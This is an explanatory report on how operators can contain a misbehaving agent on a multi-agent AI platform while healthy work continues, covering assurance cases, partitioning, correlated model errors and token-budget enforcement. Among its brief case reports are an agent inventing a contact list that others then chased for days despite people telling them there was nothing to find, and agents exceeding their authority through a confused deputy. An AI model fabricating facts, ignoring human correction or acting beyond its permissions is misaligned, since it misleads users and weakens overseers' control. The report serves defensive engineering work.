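# Evidence that a multi-agent AI platform can contain a misbehaving agent while the others keep working

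## What partial failure means on a platform of AI agents

A multi-agent AI platform is software that runs several AI agents which pass work to one another and share tools, data or computing resources. An insurer might use one to read, assess and pay claims, and a software company might use one to write and test code. Sooner or later an agent misbehaves, meaning that its outputs or actions depart from its assigned task or limits. The cause may be error, corrupted input, manipulation or the agent's own choice of method. The operator then wants to keep the damage within a known boundary, which engineers call containment, and to keep the other agents working. Computer network engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They call it partial failure, a state in which some parts of a system have failed while others still work. The evidence an operator would need to show that a platform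 can do both depends on how its agents work, what they share and how they go wrong.

### Agents and what they share

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that learned from vast quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model alone can only answer, and it becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes three steps in this loop. The agent plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats. The framework divides the surrounding software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the loop by turning the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and it can hold an action until a person approves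 it. The scaffold gives the model its tools and services, such as a database search or a memory. The framework does not count a fixed chain of model calls without the loop as an agent. This difference matters when something breaks, because an agent that meets a refusal can try another way, and nobody has specified in advance what it will try or how many times the loop will run.

Agents affect one another through links, which may be structured calls from one program to another, messages in ordinary English, or files that both agents can read and write. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, describes several ways of arranging agents. In one, an orchestrator agent breaks a task into parts, delegates each part to a specialised agent and assembles the results. The specialised agents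 generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad decision by the orchestrator reaches all of them. In another, each department runs its own long-lived agent. These agents exchange messages less often, but they may draw on the same limited resources.

That last kind of connection is easy to overlook. Two agents that never exchange a message may still share files, a login, an underlying model, or an allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers count to measure usage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists problems with shared files: agents reading out-of-date copies, agents overwriting each other's changes, and records with no clear owner.

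Densely connected platforms were still uncommon in mid-2026. The Gradient Institute consulted a small selection of companies, which had many agents but had seldom connected them across business functions. Where they did chain agents, a router typically passed a query to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. The main exception was coding tools, which already start groups of worker agents in parallel.

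### Partial failure before agents

In *distribution*, an email to his colleagues, Leslie Lamport (1987) wryly defined a distributed system as one in which the failure of a computer you had never heard of can leave your own unusable. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994), in *A Note on Distributed Computing*, contrasted such failures with those on a single machine, where a failure either brings down everything that was working together or can be detected by the operating system. Across several machines, one component can stop while the rest continue, and no central authority can work out which one stopped and inform the others. A caller cannot tell a broken network link from a failed computer at the far end.

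A program that cannot tell what has failed has to guess, and the guess can do more damage than the failure. Waldo and colleagues imagine a program that places work requests in a queue and sometimes gets no reply in time. Its programmer makes it retry until it succeeds, which stops the time-outs but sends some requests through two, three or four times because the earlier attempts had arrived. Waiting is no safer, as happened with NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Under its usual settings, programs waited for a crashed server to return, so workstations with no apparent connection to that server froze.

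*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gave the field much of its vocabulary. A system suffers a partial failure when it loses one or more of its functions but still offers the others, in what the paper calls a degraded mode. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive stops being correct. Containment means breaking the chain through which a failure spreads from one component to another. When component A fails, its incorrect service reaches component B as an external fault, produces an error inside B, and may make B fail too.

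The chain is easiest to break when a failing component stops producing output, and engineers often design components to fail this way. Drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure service, *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) argued that standard recovery mechanisms assume a component is either working correctly or stopped, whereas most of the serious incidents came from components that were neither. The paper defines a gray failure as one that at least one user of the system detects but the system's own monitor does not. A typical monitor listens for a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running. If the part that handles requests jams but the part that sends the heartbeat keeps working, the monitor reports the component as healthy and nobody starts a repair.

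In one of their cases, removing a faulty server was a reasonable decision but helped bring down healthy ones. A storage server was running out of capacity, and a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned work to it. The server crashed, rebooted, received more work and crashed again, until a detector took it out of service. This put more load on the remaining servers, some of which then failed in the same way, and the failures cascaded.

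### Why agents make it harder

Unlike a crashed service, a misbehaving agent may keep answering promptly, in good English and in the expected format. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of gray failure to agents that remain reachable and return well-formed responses, but whose ability to solve some tasks has dropped below its normal level. Neither heartbeats nor a single bad answer can reveal this drop. Healthy agents also make mistakes, so the paper reserves the term for a sustained decline. An operator therefore has to judge a misbehaving agent partly on accumulated evidence, while the agent is still working.

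Network protocols use checksums and other devices to expose damaged messages, but a message between agents written in English can lose a condition or a piece of evidence and still be readable. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents and found that about a fifth of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. Reid and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent typically accepts a flawed input as valid, where a human colleague might query it. They give the example of an imagined manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The purchasing, planning and logistics agents then do their own jobs correctly, but they order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times too many units.

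Something similar happened in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and from then on the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, who recount the episode in the 2026 framework, four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The false belief spread partly through a shared folder, which a monitor that read only the agents' messages would have missed.

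*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an analysis of eight weeks of failures in one working agent system, calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". In the most alarming cases, a user received confident, grammatical reports of crises that did not exist, even though every component in the pipeline had worked. Thousands of automated tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Eight weeks of data from one system cannot establish how common such failures are, but they do show that these failures can occur even when every component passes its checks.

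### Four kinds of fault

In the familiar kind of partial failure, an agent stops because its process crashes or the model behind it no longer responds. The agents that need its output wait, so the harm is mostly delay, as long as nothing retries blindly or invents the missing answer.

An agent can also fail by using too much of a shared allowance, such as tokens or calls to a service. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that kept running after reaching their goal, checked the same thing in endless loops, or made runaway calls to outside services. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in live systems, including token overruns and unlimited retries. An agent can overuse the allowance even when every call is legitimate and every answer is correct. This harms the other agents that share the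 allowance, including those that never interact with the one at fault.

Wrong content spreads differently, along the paths the data takes. One survey respondent said that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, rather than syntax errors. A format check won't catch these, and neither will a spending limit, because a wrong figure uses no more tokens than a right one.

An agent can also fail by exceeding its authority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) counts tool use that violates access constraints as a safety failure. On a platform, an agent without permission for an action can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may carry out the request as though somebody had approved it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The log then shows an authorised agent acting within its permissions. The output may also be accurate, since an agent that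 reads a customer's medical file without permission can still summarise it correctly.

These faults can occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a spending cap stops an endless loop but doesn't catch a false figure, and checking figures doesn't help an agent that is waiting for tokens.

### The double claim

The operator wants to claim that when one agent misbehaves, no harm spreads beyond a stated boundary, and that healthy work, meaning tasks that do not depend on the faulty agent's output, continues. Avižienis and colleagues treat the corresponding properties, safety and availability, as separate attributes of a system. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences and availability as readiness for correct service.

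The claim has two halves, containing the faulty agent and keeping the others working, and each is easy to achieve alone. An operator who switches off the whole platform at the first alarm will stop the harm from spreading, but will also stop all the work. An operator who does nothing keeps the unaffected agents running along with the faulty one, although if the faulty agent is using up a shared allowance, the others will soon have to stop too. A successful test of an emergency stop therefore supports only the first half of the claim, and a record of uninterrupted service supports only the second. An assurance case, the structured argument in which an operator sets out evidence for such a claim, has to support both halves for the same fault over the same period.

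Keeping the other agents working also requires deciding which work is healthy, which is less obvious than it sounds. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for repairing agent applications while they run, points out that a failed run can contain a chain of affected steps beside other work that is still useful. Restarting everything repeats the good work and may reproduce the failure. In the paper's example, agents plan a trip on a budget of $3,000. One agent returns a reply that breaks off halfway, and repeating that single step is enough to recover the missing information. Later the plan combines $2,880 of accommodation with $720 of transport. Both entries are valid, but together they exceed the budget by $600, so the system keeps the route and the transport and searches again for accommodation. No single agent had returned a bad record this time, so the problem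 had to be found by tracing which results depended on which, rather than by sorting agents into faulty and healthy.

### An invented example: the claims platform

In this invented example, an insurer runs six agents that share a limit of 1,000,000 model tokens a minute. The platform handles one claim a minute and releases each payment 30 minutes after the document reader has read the claim document. A payment is a protected action, meaning that it has effects outside the platform and the platform must never take it on faulty data.

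At 10:00 the reader starts reporting amounts ten times too high, so a repair bill for $840 becomes $8,400. It also starts retrying rejected work endlessly. It keeps responding in its usual format.

| Agent (invented example) | Its work | Its position after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assigns the steps of each claim and collects the results | Still sends new documents to the reader |
| Document reader | Extracts amounts and details from documents | Faulty: wrong amounts, endless retries |
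| Assessor | Works out what the policy covers | Receives wrong amounts for every document read since 10:00 |
| Payment agent | Releases the money | Has correct claims to pay until 10:29; could make the first wrong payment at 10:30 |
| Letter writer | Informs customers of the outcome | Has correct and wrong claims to write about |
| Renewals agent | Prepares policy renewals | Never uses the reader's output, but shares the token limit |

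The reader therefore has two of the four faults, and they spread by different routes. The wrong amounts pass from the reader to the assessor and then to the payment agent, where they can do no financial harm for half an hour. The retries could stop the renewals agent much sooner by using up the shared million tokens, even though every renewal is correct and none of the wrong amounts have reached that agent.

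Shutting down the payment agent would prevent every wrong payment, but it would also block correct ones. The payments due from 10:00 to 10:29 are for documents that the reader handled between 9:30 and 9:59, when it was still accurate. At 10:10, the claims awaiting payment include about twenty from that period and up to eleven later ones that the fault may have affected. To contain the fault while the other agents keep working, the platform has to hold back the later claims, pay the earlier ones on time, and leave the renewals agent enough tokens to work.

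## The containment claim and the kinds of evidence for it

No single document or test can show that a platform contains a misbehaving agent while the others keep working, so the operator has to combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the parts of such a case. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that justifies a claim. The argument links the two in small steps, each deriving a broader claim from narrower ones, until it reaches the claim the operator wants people to accept. The argument also rests on assumptions about where the system will run, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider these assumptions among the hardest things to get right.

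The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases, the best-known kind of assurance case, in 1965, after a fire at Windscale in 1957. According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, this was part of a change in regulation under which the regulator would set the goals and the company, which knew its own technology best, would work out how to meet them and defend its answer. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

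Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim, which GSN calls a goal, goes in a rectangle above the claims that support it. Parallelograms describe how the engineers split a goal into smaller ones, circles at the bottom refer to evidence, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond under a goal marks it as one that nobody has supported yet. The diagram lets a reader see quickly which claims lack support, although drawing it doesn't make the argument sound.

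Some assurance cases also record defeaters, which are findings that would undo a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Evidence could disprove this claim because it specifies a system, a period and a limit, whereas "the platform is resilient" is too vague to disprove.

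### Breaking the claim down

In the invented example, the insurer might claim that when any one of its six agents misbehaves, the platform makes no payment based on that agent's faulty output and finishes on time every task that does not depend on that agent. The claim assumes that only one agent goes wrong at a time, that money can leave only through the payment agent, and that the outside company's language model service stays available. If that service fails, all six agents stop and the claim does not apply.

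The claim has six sub-claims, each with its own evidence. The table applies them to the document reader's fault, which leaves 30 minutes before the first wrong payment. A budget is an enforced limit on what an agent may consume.

| Sub-claim (invented example) | Design document | Test result | Operating record | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption stays within bounds | Token budget for each agent, enforced by software outside the agent | Renewals agent keeps its share while the reader retries endlessly | Tokens used by each agent, matched to the model provider's bill | Retries that the budget does not count |
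| State stays separate | List of the files, memory, logins and queues that each agent can reach | Every attempt by the reader to write to the assessor's memory fails | Log of permitted and refused access | A login that two agents share |
| Staff learn of faults in time | Checks on amounts, with a deadline well inside 30 minutes | Time from a planted tenfold error to the alarm | Times of past faults and alarms | A wrong amount that comes to light only after payment |
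| The platform stops the right agents | Map of which agents use whose output | A trial stop halts the reader and holds every claim it has read since the fault | Past stop orders, with the claims held | A retry process that outlives the reader |
| Healthy work continues | List of tasks that need nothing from the faulty agent | Correct payments and renewals finish on time during the trial stop | Completion times during past stops | Correct payments stuck in a queue behind suspect ones |
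| The records are true | Rules on what the platform logs and who can alter it | Investigators reconstruct a planted fault from the logs alone | Payment log compared with the bank's records | A payment at the bank with no log entry |

Design documents, tests and operating records cannot replace one another as evidence. A design document shows what the engineers intended, but the software may behave differently. A test shows only how the software handled the faults that the testers thought to try. An operating record comes from real use but covers only faults that have occurred, so a platform that has never had a serious fault has no record of containing one.

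Test results are also specific to the system tested. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger that ties each piece of evidence to a particular deployment and set of tests, and does not allow its reuse for another deployment. Under that rule, a successful test on a copy of the insurer's platform with a higher token limit would not support the claim about the live platform, and an old test might no longer count after the insurer changed a model.

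A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a provider of verification services that examined its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have captured only part of the content, and in 74 cases the reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. A cryptographic fingerprint of such a reading would be authentic but would cover only the beginning of the content. Similarly, the insurer's token log could be tamper-proof and still omit the retries.

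### Separation in cars and aircraft

Engineers were limiting programs' resource use and keeping their state separate long before language models existed, because cars and aircraft also run several programs on one computer. ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers must develop all programs that share a control computer to the level the most critical one requires. They can avoid this by putting the programs in separate partitions and ensuring freedom from interference, meaning that one program cannot disturb another.

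This covers memory, timing and the exchange of information. A memory protection unit stops one program from reading or overwriting another's data. A watchdog monitors the whole computer to make sure that each task runs in order and for its allotted time. End-to-end protection prevents software along the way from corrupting messages between computers. The rough equivalents on an agent platform are separate files and memory, token budgets, and protected messages. The incentive to separate is similar too, because if the insurer cannot separate the renewals agent from the payment agent, it has to scrutinise both as strictly as it would the payment agent alone.

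Aircraft makers traditionally ran the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions on separate computers. This was expensive, but a fault in one function had few ways to spread to another. When the industry began planning to run several functions on one computer, Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, proposed a criterion he called the Gold Standard, which requires the shared system to contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and its own dedicated lines to the others.

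Rushby divided this requirement into spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or operating its devices. Controllers lost the Phobos I spacecraft, which lacked this protection, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another gets from shared resources, including its speed and delay.

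He also gave a version that is easier to test, which requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. Under this standard, a program will run the same way whether the other partitions are empty or busy. The insurer could process the same batch of renewals three times, with the reader switched off, working normally, and retrying endlessly. If the retries slow the renewals down, the budgets are not separating the two agents. Language models can answer the same input differently, so the insurer would have to compare completion times over many runs rather than look for identical output.

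Partitions that look separate may still share resources. According to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), virtual partitions on one piece of hardware still share caches and internal connections, so the timing of one depends on the others. Two agents with separate token budgets may likewise wait in the same queue at the model provider.

### Where the comparison breaks down

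Partitioning cannot protect an agent from a message that it is supposed to receive. Rushby saw in 1999 that the testable version of his standard needed an exception for intended communication. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) explained that even with partitioning, a faulty component can harm the others by supplying faulty data or by doing its own job incorrectly. The wrong payments in the claims platform would arise in this way. Perfect partitioning would protect the renewals agent from the reader, but the assessor would still receive a repair bill for $8,400.

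Rushby's answer was to specify how each component behaves when its neighbours fail. An aircraft's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data is intact and recent, and does something safe if it isn't. Engineers can then certify the thrust reverser on stated assumptions about the engine controller, including how the controller behaves after a failure. They also have to rule out a "domino effect", in which one component's failure degrades a second, whose poorer output degrades the first further, and so on.

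An agent platform can borrow this approach, but the assumptions are much harder to specify for free text than for a sensor reading, where engineers can state the valid range and how old the reading may be. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing paragraphs. This makes a missing amount immediately obvious, but not a wrong one, because $8,400 is as valid an entry as $840. The insurer also cannot count on the next agent to notice the error. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of planning, executing and reviewing agents, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

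Text can also change what the receiving agent does. Rushby advised that no component should let another determine its flow of control, meaning the order of its steps. An agent built on a language model breaks this rule by design, because the text it receives helps determine its next step. A sentence in a claim document could therefore divert the assessor to a different task, as well as give it a wrong number.

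### When two checks fail together

The insurer could check the amounts before paying, and add a second check in case the first one fails. If each check misses 2% of wrong amounts and the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.04% of wrong amounts (0.02 × 0.02). But one cause might defeat both checks, such as a blurred scan or a weakness in a model that both use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

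The beta-factor model is the usual way to allow for it. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general. The model divides a component's failures into independent ones and those whose cause disables the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction. If each of two checks fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

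βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each check fails 2% of the time (p) and a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable every check at once (β). Shared causes then make two checks fail together 0.2% of the time, and independent failures coincide about another 0.03% of the time (0.018 × 0.018). The total is about 0.23%, nearly six times the 0.04% expected if the checks were fully independent. A third check of the same kind would barely help, because a shared cause would disable it too. All three would fail together about 0.20% of the time, compared with 0.0008% if they were independent.

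The tenth is only an illustration, and the real value is hard to know. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation from later theory is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail on the same ones even if they share no code.

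Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

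The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a beta factor, nor does it mean that models share 60% of their errors. It does show a weakness in a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. Such a checker raises an alarm whenever the answers differ, even if its own is also wrong, but it approves an error that it repeats. The study paired only different models, and a checker built on the same model as the agent would probably repeat more of its errors, since related models tended to agree more. Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models, and each judge overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same provider.

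How much a second reader helps the insurer depends on why the first one failed. If the model overlooked a faint decimal point, another copy of it may well overlook it too. If a bug in the software around the model multiplied the amounts, a copy running outside that software would give the right figure.

Adding different models helps less than one might hope. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as standard models of correlation predicted. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract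 official hazard warnings for nine chemicals. Voting protected against the weakest model, which failed in 30 of its 70 harder runs, but did not clearly beat the best, which failed in none. Nine chemicals are too few for a firm ranking. They also point out that, regardless of the sample, the software that combines the votes can fail, and extra models cannot make up for that.

Independent models are of little use if they all rely on the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers that needed two votes to reach a decision. The panel failed on 0.7% of unsafe tasks under normal conditions and on 96.7% when a retrieval fault affected all three reviewers.

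Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to avoid relying on the models where they can. They consider a near-complete understanding of a learned model infeasible, so they would rather guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered parts that people can understand. The insurer could have an ordinary program compare each amount with an invoice the repair shop filed electronically. That program might also fail, but not because of a blurred scan or a model's blind spot.

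### The dispute over safety cases for AI

People who write safety cases for AI disagree about how much of the older method to keep. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional cases depend on fixed specifications and known ways of failing. But developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. The paper therefore offers reusable templates with standard types of claim, argument and evidence. For systems whose output has no agreed right answer, one pattern compares the system's risk with that of the existing process.

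In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for the most advanced AI models neglect much of the method used in other industries. Engineers in those industries start by identifying hazards, and they maintain the case from early design until the system goes out of service. The AI cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. They contrast this with aerospace, where confidence comes from engineering decisions throughout development and testing is only one step. They also criticise a published case for attaching evidence directly to a claim that there is no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the evidence is enough.

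There are partial replies to this criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise briefly discusses risk assessment and development, and that one influential framework allows for use during training. Lee and colleagues' proposal, which was not a response to these critics, includes risk assessments at the design stage and updates the case after each round of testing. Habli, who co-wrote the criticism, had already proposed with other colleagues a case that covers the whole system around a model and the people affected by it. A more basic doubt is whether safety cases work as a form of regulation. Habli and colleagues note that critics find little robust evidence that they do, and that a review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted how a case can become a paper exercise.

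The hazard analysis that the critics demand would be cheap for the insurer, and useful because it would expose a gap in the earlier claim, which mentions only payments. The letter writer could tell a customer that $8,400 is on its way before any money leaves the platform, so the insurer would have to treat letters as protected actions too. The insurer is unlikely to find a template that covers such interactions, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that current frameworks are only beginning to address multi-agent deployments.

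### What the EU AI Act asks for

European law pursues some of the same aims without requiring an assurance case. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lives and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Under the article, technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve robustness. The article sets no maximum failure rate, and a backup that runs on the same model as the original could count as redundancy and still fail for the same reason.

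These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a platform that only pays repair claims would probably fall outside it.

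## Budget limits and the records they leave

A budget limits spending, and on a shared platform it also keeps one agent from using up the capacity the others need. In the invented example, the document reader normally uses 100,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens a minute that the insurer's agents share. When it retries endlessly, its use rises to 950,000, leaving 50,000 for the other five agents combined. If the insurer caps the reader at 200,000, twice its normal use, the others still have 800,000.

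Model providers' own limits make this kind of crowding likely. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, the company limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute across a customer's whole organisation. Once one agent has used up the allowance, the others on the account get errors too. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page describes how customers can set lower limits for individual workspaces, which are divisions of an account, to protect the rest from overuse. The insurer would need to cap the reader's requests as well as its tokens, because many small retries could exhaust the shared request limit while using few tokens.

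The limit also needs to apply per minute to protect the other agents. A daily allowance of 20 million tokens would cap the reader's share of the bill, but at 950,000 tokens a minute, the reader could crowd out the others for 21 minutes before reaching it.

Agents can crowd one another out even when none of them is faulty. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which 11 coding agents started at once on one account. Three failed with network errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service had enough capacity to serve all 11 in turn. The team then built a gateway, a program that every call must pass through, which limits simultaneous calls, retries failed ones and gives each agent a token ceiling. In tests against a simulated model service, five agents ran without failures. With ten or more, 72–100% failed without the gateway and 0–18% failed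 with it. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they could not recover from, so agents that retry by themselves would probably fail less often without a gateway than these did. Retrying was also the gateway's most helpful feature. In a replay of the original incident, 82% of the agents still failed when the gateway only limited simultaneous calls. The tests therefore support coordinating access to a shared service, but they provide little evidence of how much the token ceilings contributed.

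### Counting afterwards or reserving beforehand

The simpler way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost after each call and refuse the next one once the total reaches the limit. If an agent has spent $9.50 of $10 and its next call turns out to cost $3, the total reaches $12.50 before the software refuses a call.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested budget limits on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a limit of two cents. Five existing arrangements overspent in all 30 of their runs. Two tracked money only after each call, and the other three limited the number of steps, which is a poor substitute because calls vary so much in cost. Khan's software, which reserves money before each call, never overspent. The model settings made the runs nearly identical, so, as Khan acknowledges, 30 runs are much weaker evidence than 30 independent trials. The software also stayed within the limit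 in a further 160 runs with more varied output.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reserving design in four stages. The gateway first reserves the maximum cost of the call, which is the length of the request plus the longest answer the call allows. It then records that it is sending the call and sends it. When the response arrives, the gateway charges the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. Finally, it checks that the result is eligible for release before passing it to the agent.

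Suppose the insurer's reader has used 170,000 of its 200,000 tokens this minute. Its next request is 12,000 tokens long and allows an answer of up to 8,000, so the gateway reserves 20,000 and leaves 10,000. The answer takes only 3,000 tokens, so the call uses 15,000 in total. The gateway returns the unused 5,000, and the reader has 15,000 left. When the reader sends the same request again, the gateway would have to reserve 20,000, so it refuses the call without sending it. Software that counted tokens only after each call would have let this one through.

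### The delegation race

Reservations matter most when several agents draw on one budget at the same time. Suppose $10 remains and an agent starts three sub-agents. Each sub-agent checks the budget, sees $10 and makes a call that costs $8. Every check was correct at the time, but the three calls cost $24 in total. An atomic reservation prevents this by checking the balance and subtracting the amount in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The first sub-agent reserves $8, which leaves $2, so the software rejects the other two calls.

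Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents and a limit of 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. In the version without a lock, all three sub-agents passed the check before any had recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in all 30 runs. Four correctly synchronised versions never overspent. These runs were also nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens. The flawed code overspent only when three calls cost more than the limit, so an operator who tests with a generous limit could miss the bug.

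The safe versions also did less work. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so when the three sub-agents shared a locked balance of 60, only one could run, although the actual costs would have left room for two. Another version divided the 60 units equally and refused all three calls, because 20 units was too little for any of them. A test that checks only for overspending would still pass that version. With a limit of 100, it let all three run.

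Khan wrote the divided budget in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. A correctly locked counter in Python prevented overspending just as well, but a programmer can forget the lock and the program will still run.

Other systems also divide the budget when a parent agent hands work to a child. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for coordinating agents, subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's so that they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 could have given its child minus $5 and ended up with $15. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) holds back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returns whatever an agent leaves unspent to a common pool. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes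 a check, before any model call, that each agent's own costs and its children's budgets together fit within its allowance. Retries draw on the same allowance. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) charges each cost to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it in the chain, so a parent cannot get round its own limit by starting more children.

### Calls with an unknown outcome

Sometimes no response arrives to settle a reservation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, imagine a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget, and B uses it to make a second payment. A's payment then completes, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

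Waiting longer before the refund does not solve this, because a request that never arrived and a reply that is merely late look the same to the sender. Zhu and Wang instead keep the amount charged until the receiver confirms the payment, or proves that it did not happen and no longer can. If neither is possible, the amount is written off. Every unit the operator issued then has exactly one place in the accounts:

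issued = available + in transit between agents + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

An idempotency key, a label that lets a receiver recognise a repeated request, stops the same payment from being made twice but doesn't stop two different payments from drawing on the same money.

Zhu and Wang prove that their method keeps spending within the budget, provided that every payment goes through the gateway and that the gateway can enforce a maximum charge. When they crashed two cooperating processes at awkward moments, spending still stayed within the limit. Their checks also caught a deliberately broken version that gave refunds after time-outs. They did not test the method on a working platform, and it may leave money tied to an uncertain call unusable.

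The insurer would face this problem if the reader's calls were timing out. If the platform refunded every time-out, an endless loop could appear to cost nothing while the provider charged for each attempt. Agent libOS charges the reserved maximum when it cannot determine what happened. However, it counts several attempts to send a request as one call, so an operator who relied on its counts could miss some retries. Zhang warns that the counts represent neither the exact number of requests nor the provider's bill.

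### Limits on time, tools and sub-agents

A token budget does not cover everything an agent can use up. A database search may consume no tokens until its result goes back to the model, so an agent could overload the database while staying within its budget. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore sets separate limits on the number of tool calls, how long each may take, how much data it may return and how long the whole task may run. Agent libOS also counts processor time, memory and the amount of data read from and written to files.

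Sub-agents need their own limit because starting more of them multiplies every other kind of use. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide ceilings on how many run at once, how often they call outside services and how many resources they consume. They also recommend a time limit on each agent, so that a sub-agent still running after its supervisor stops will eventually shut down.

These limits cannot replace a spending limit. In Khan's tests with several providers, setups that limited only the number of steps exceeded the spending limit by up to 1,395%.

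### A catalogue of overruns

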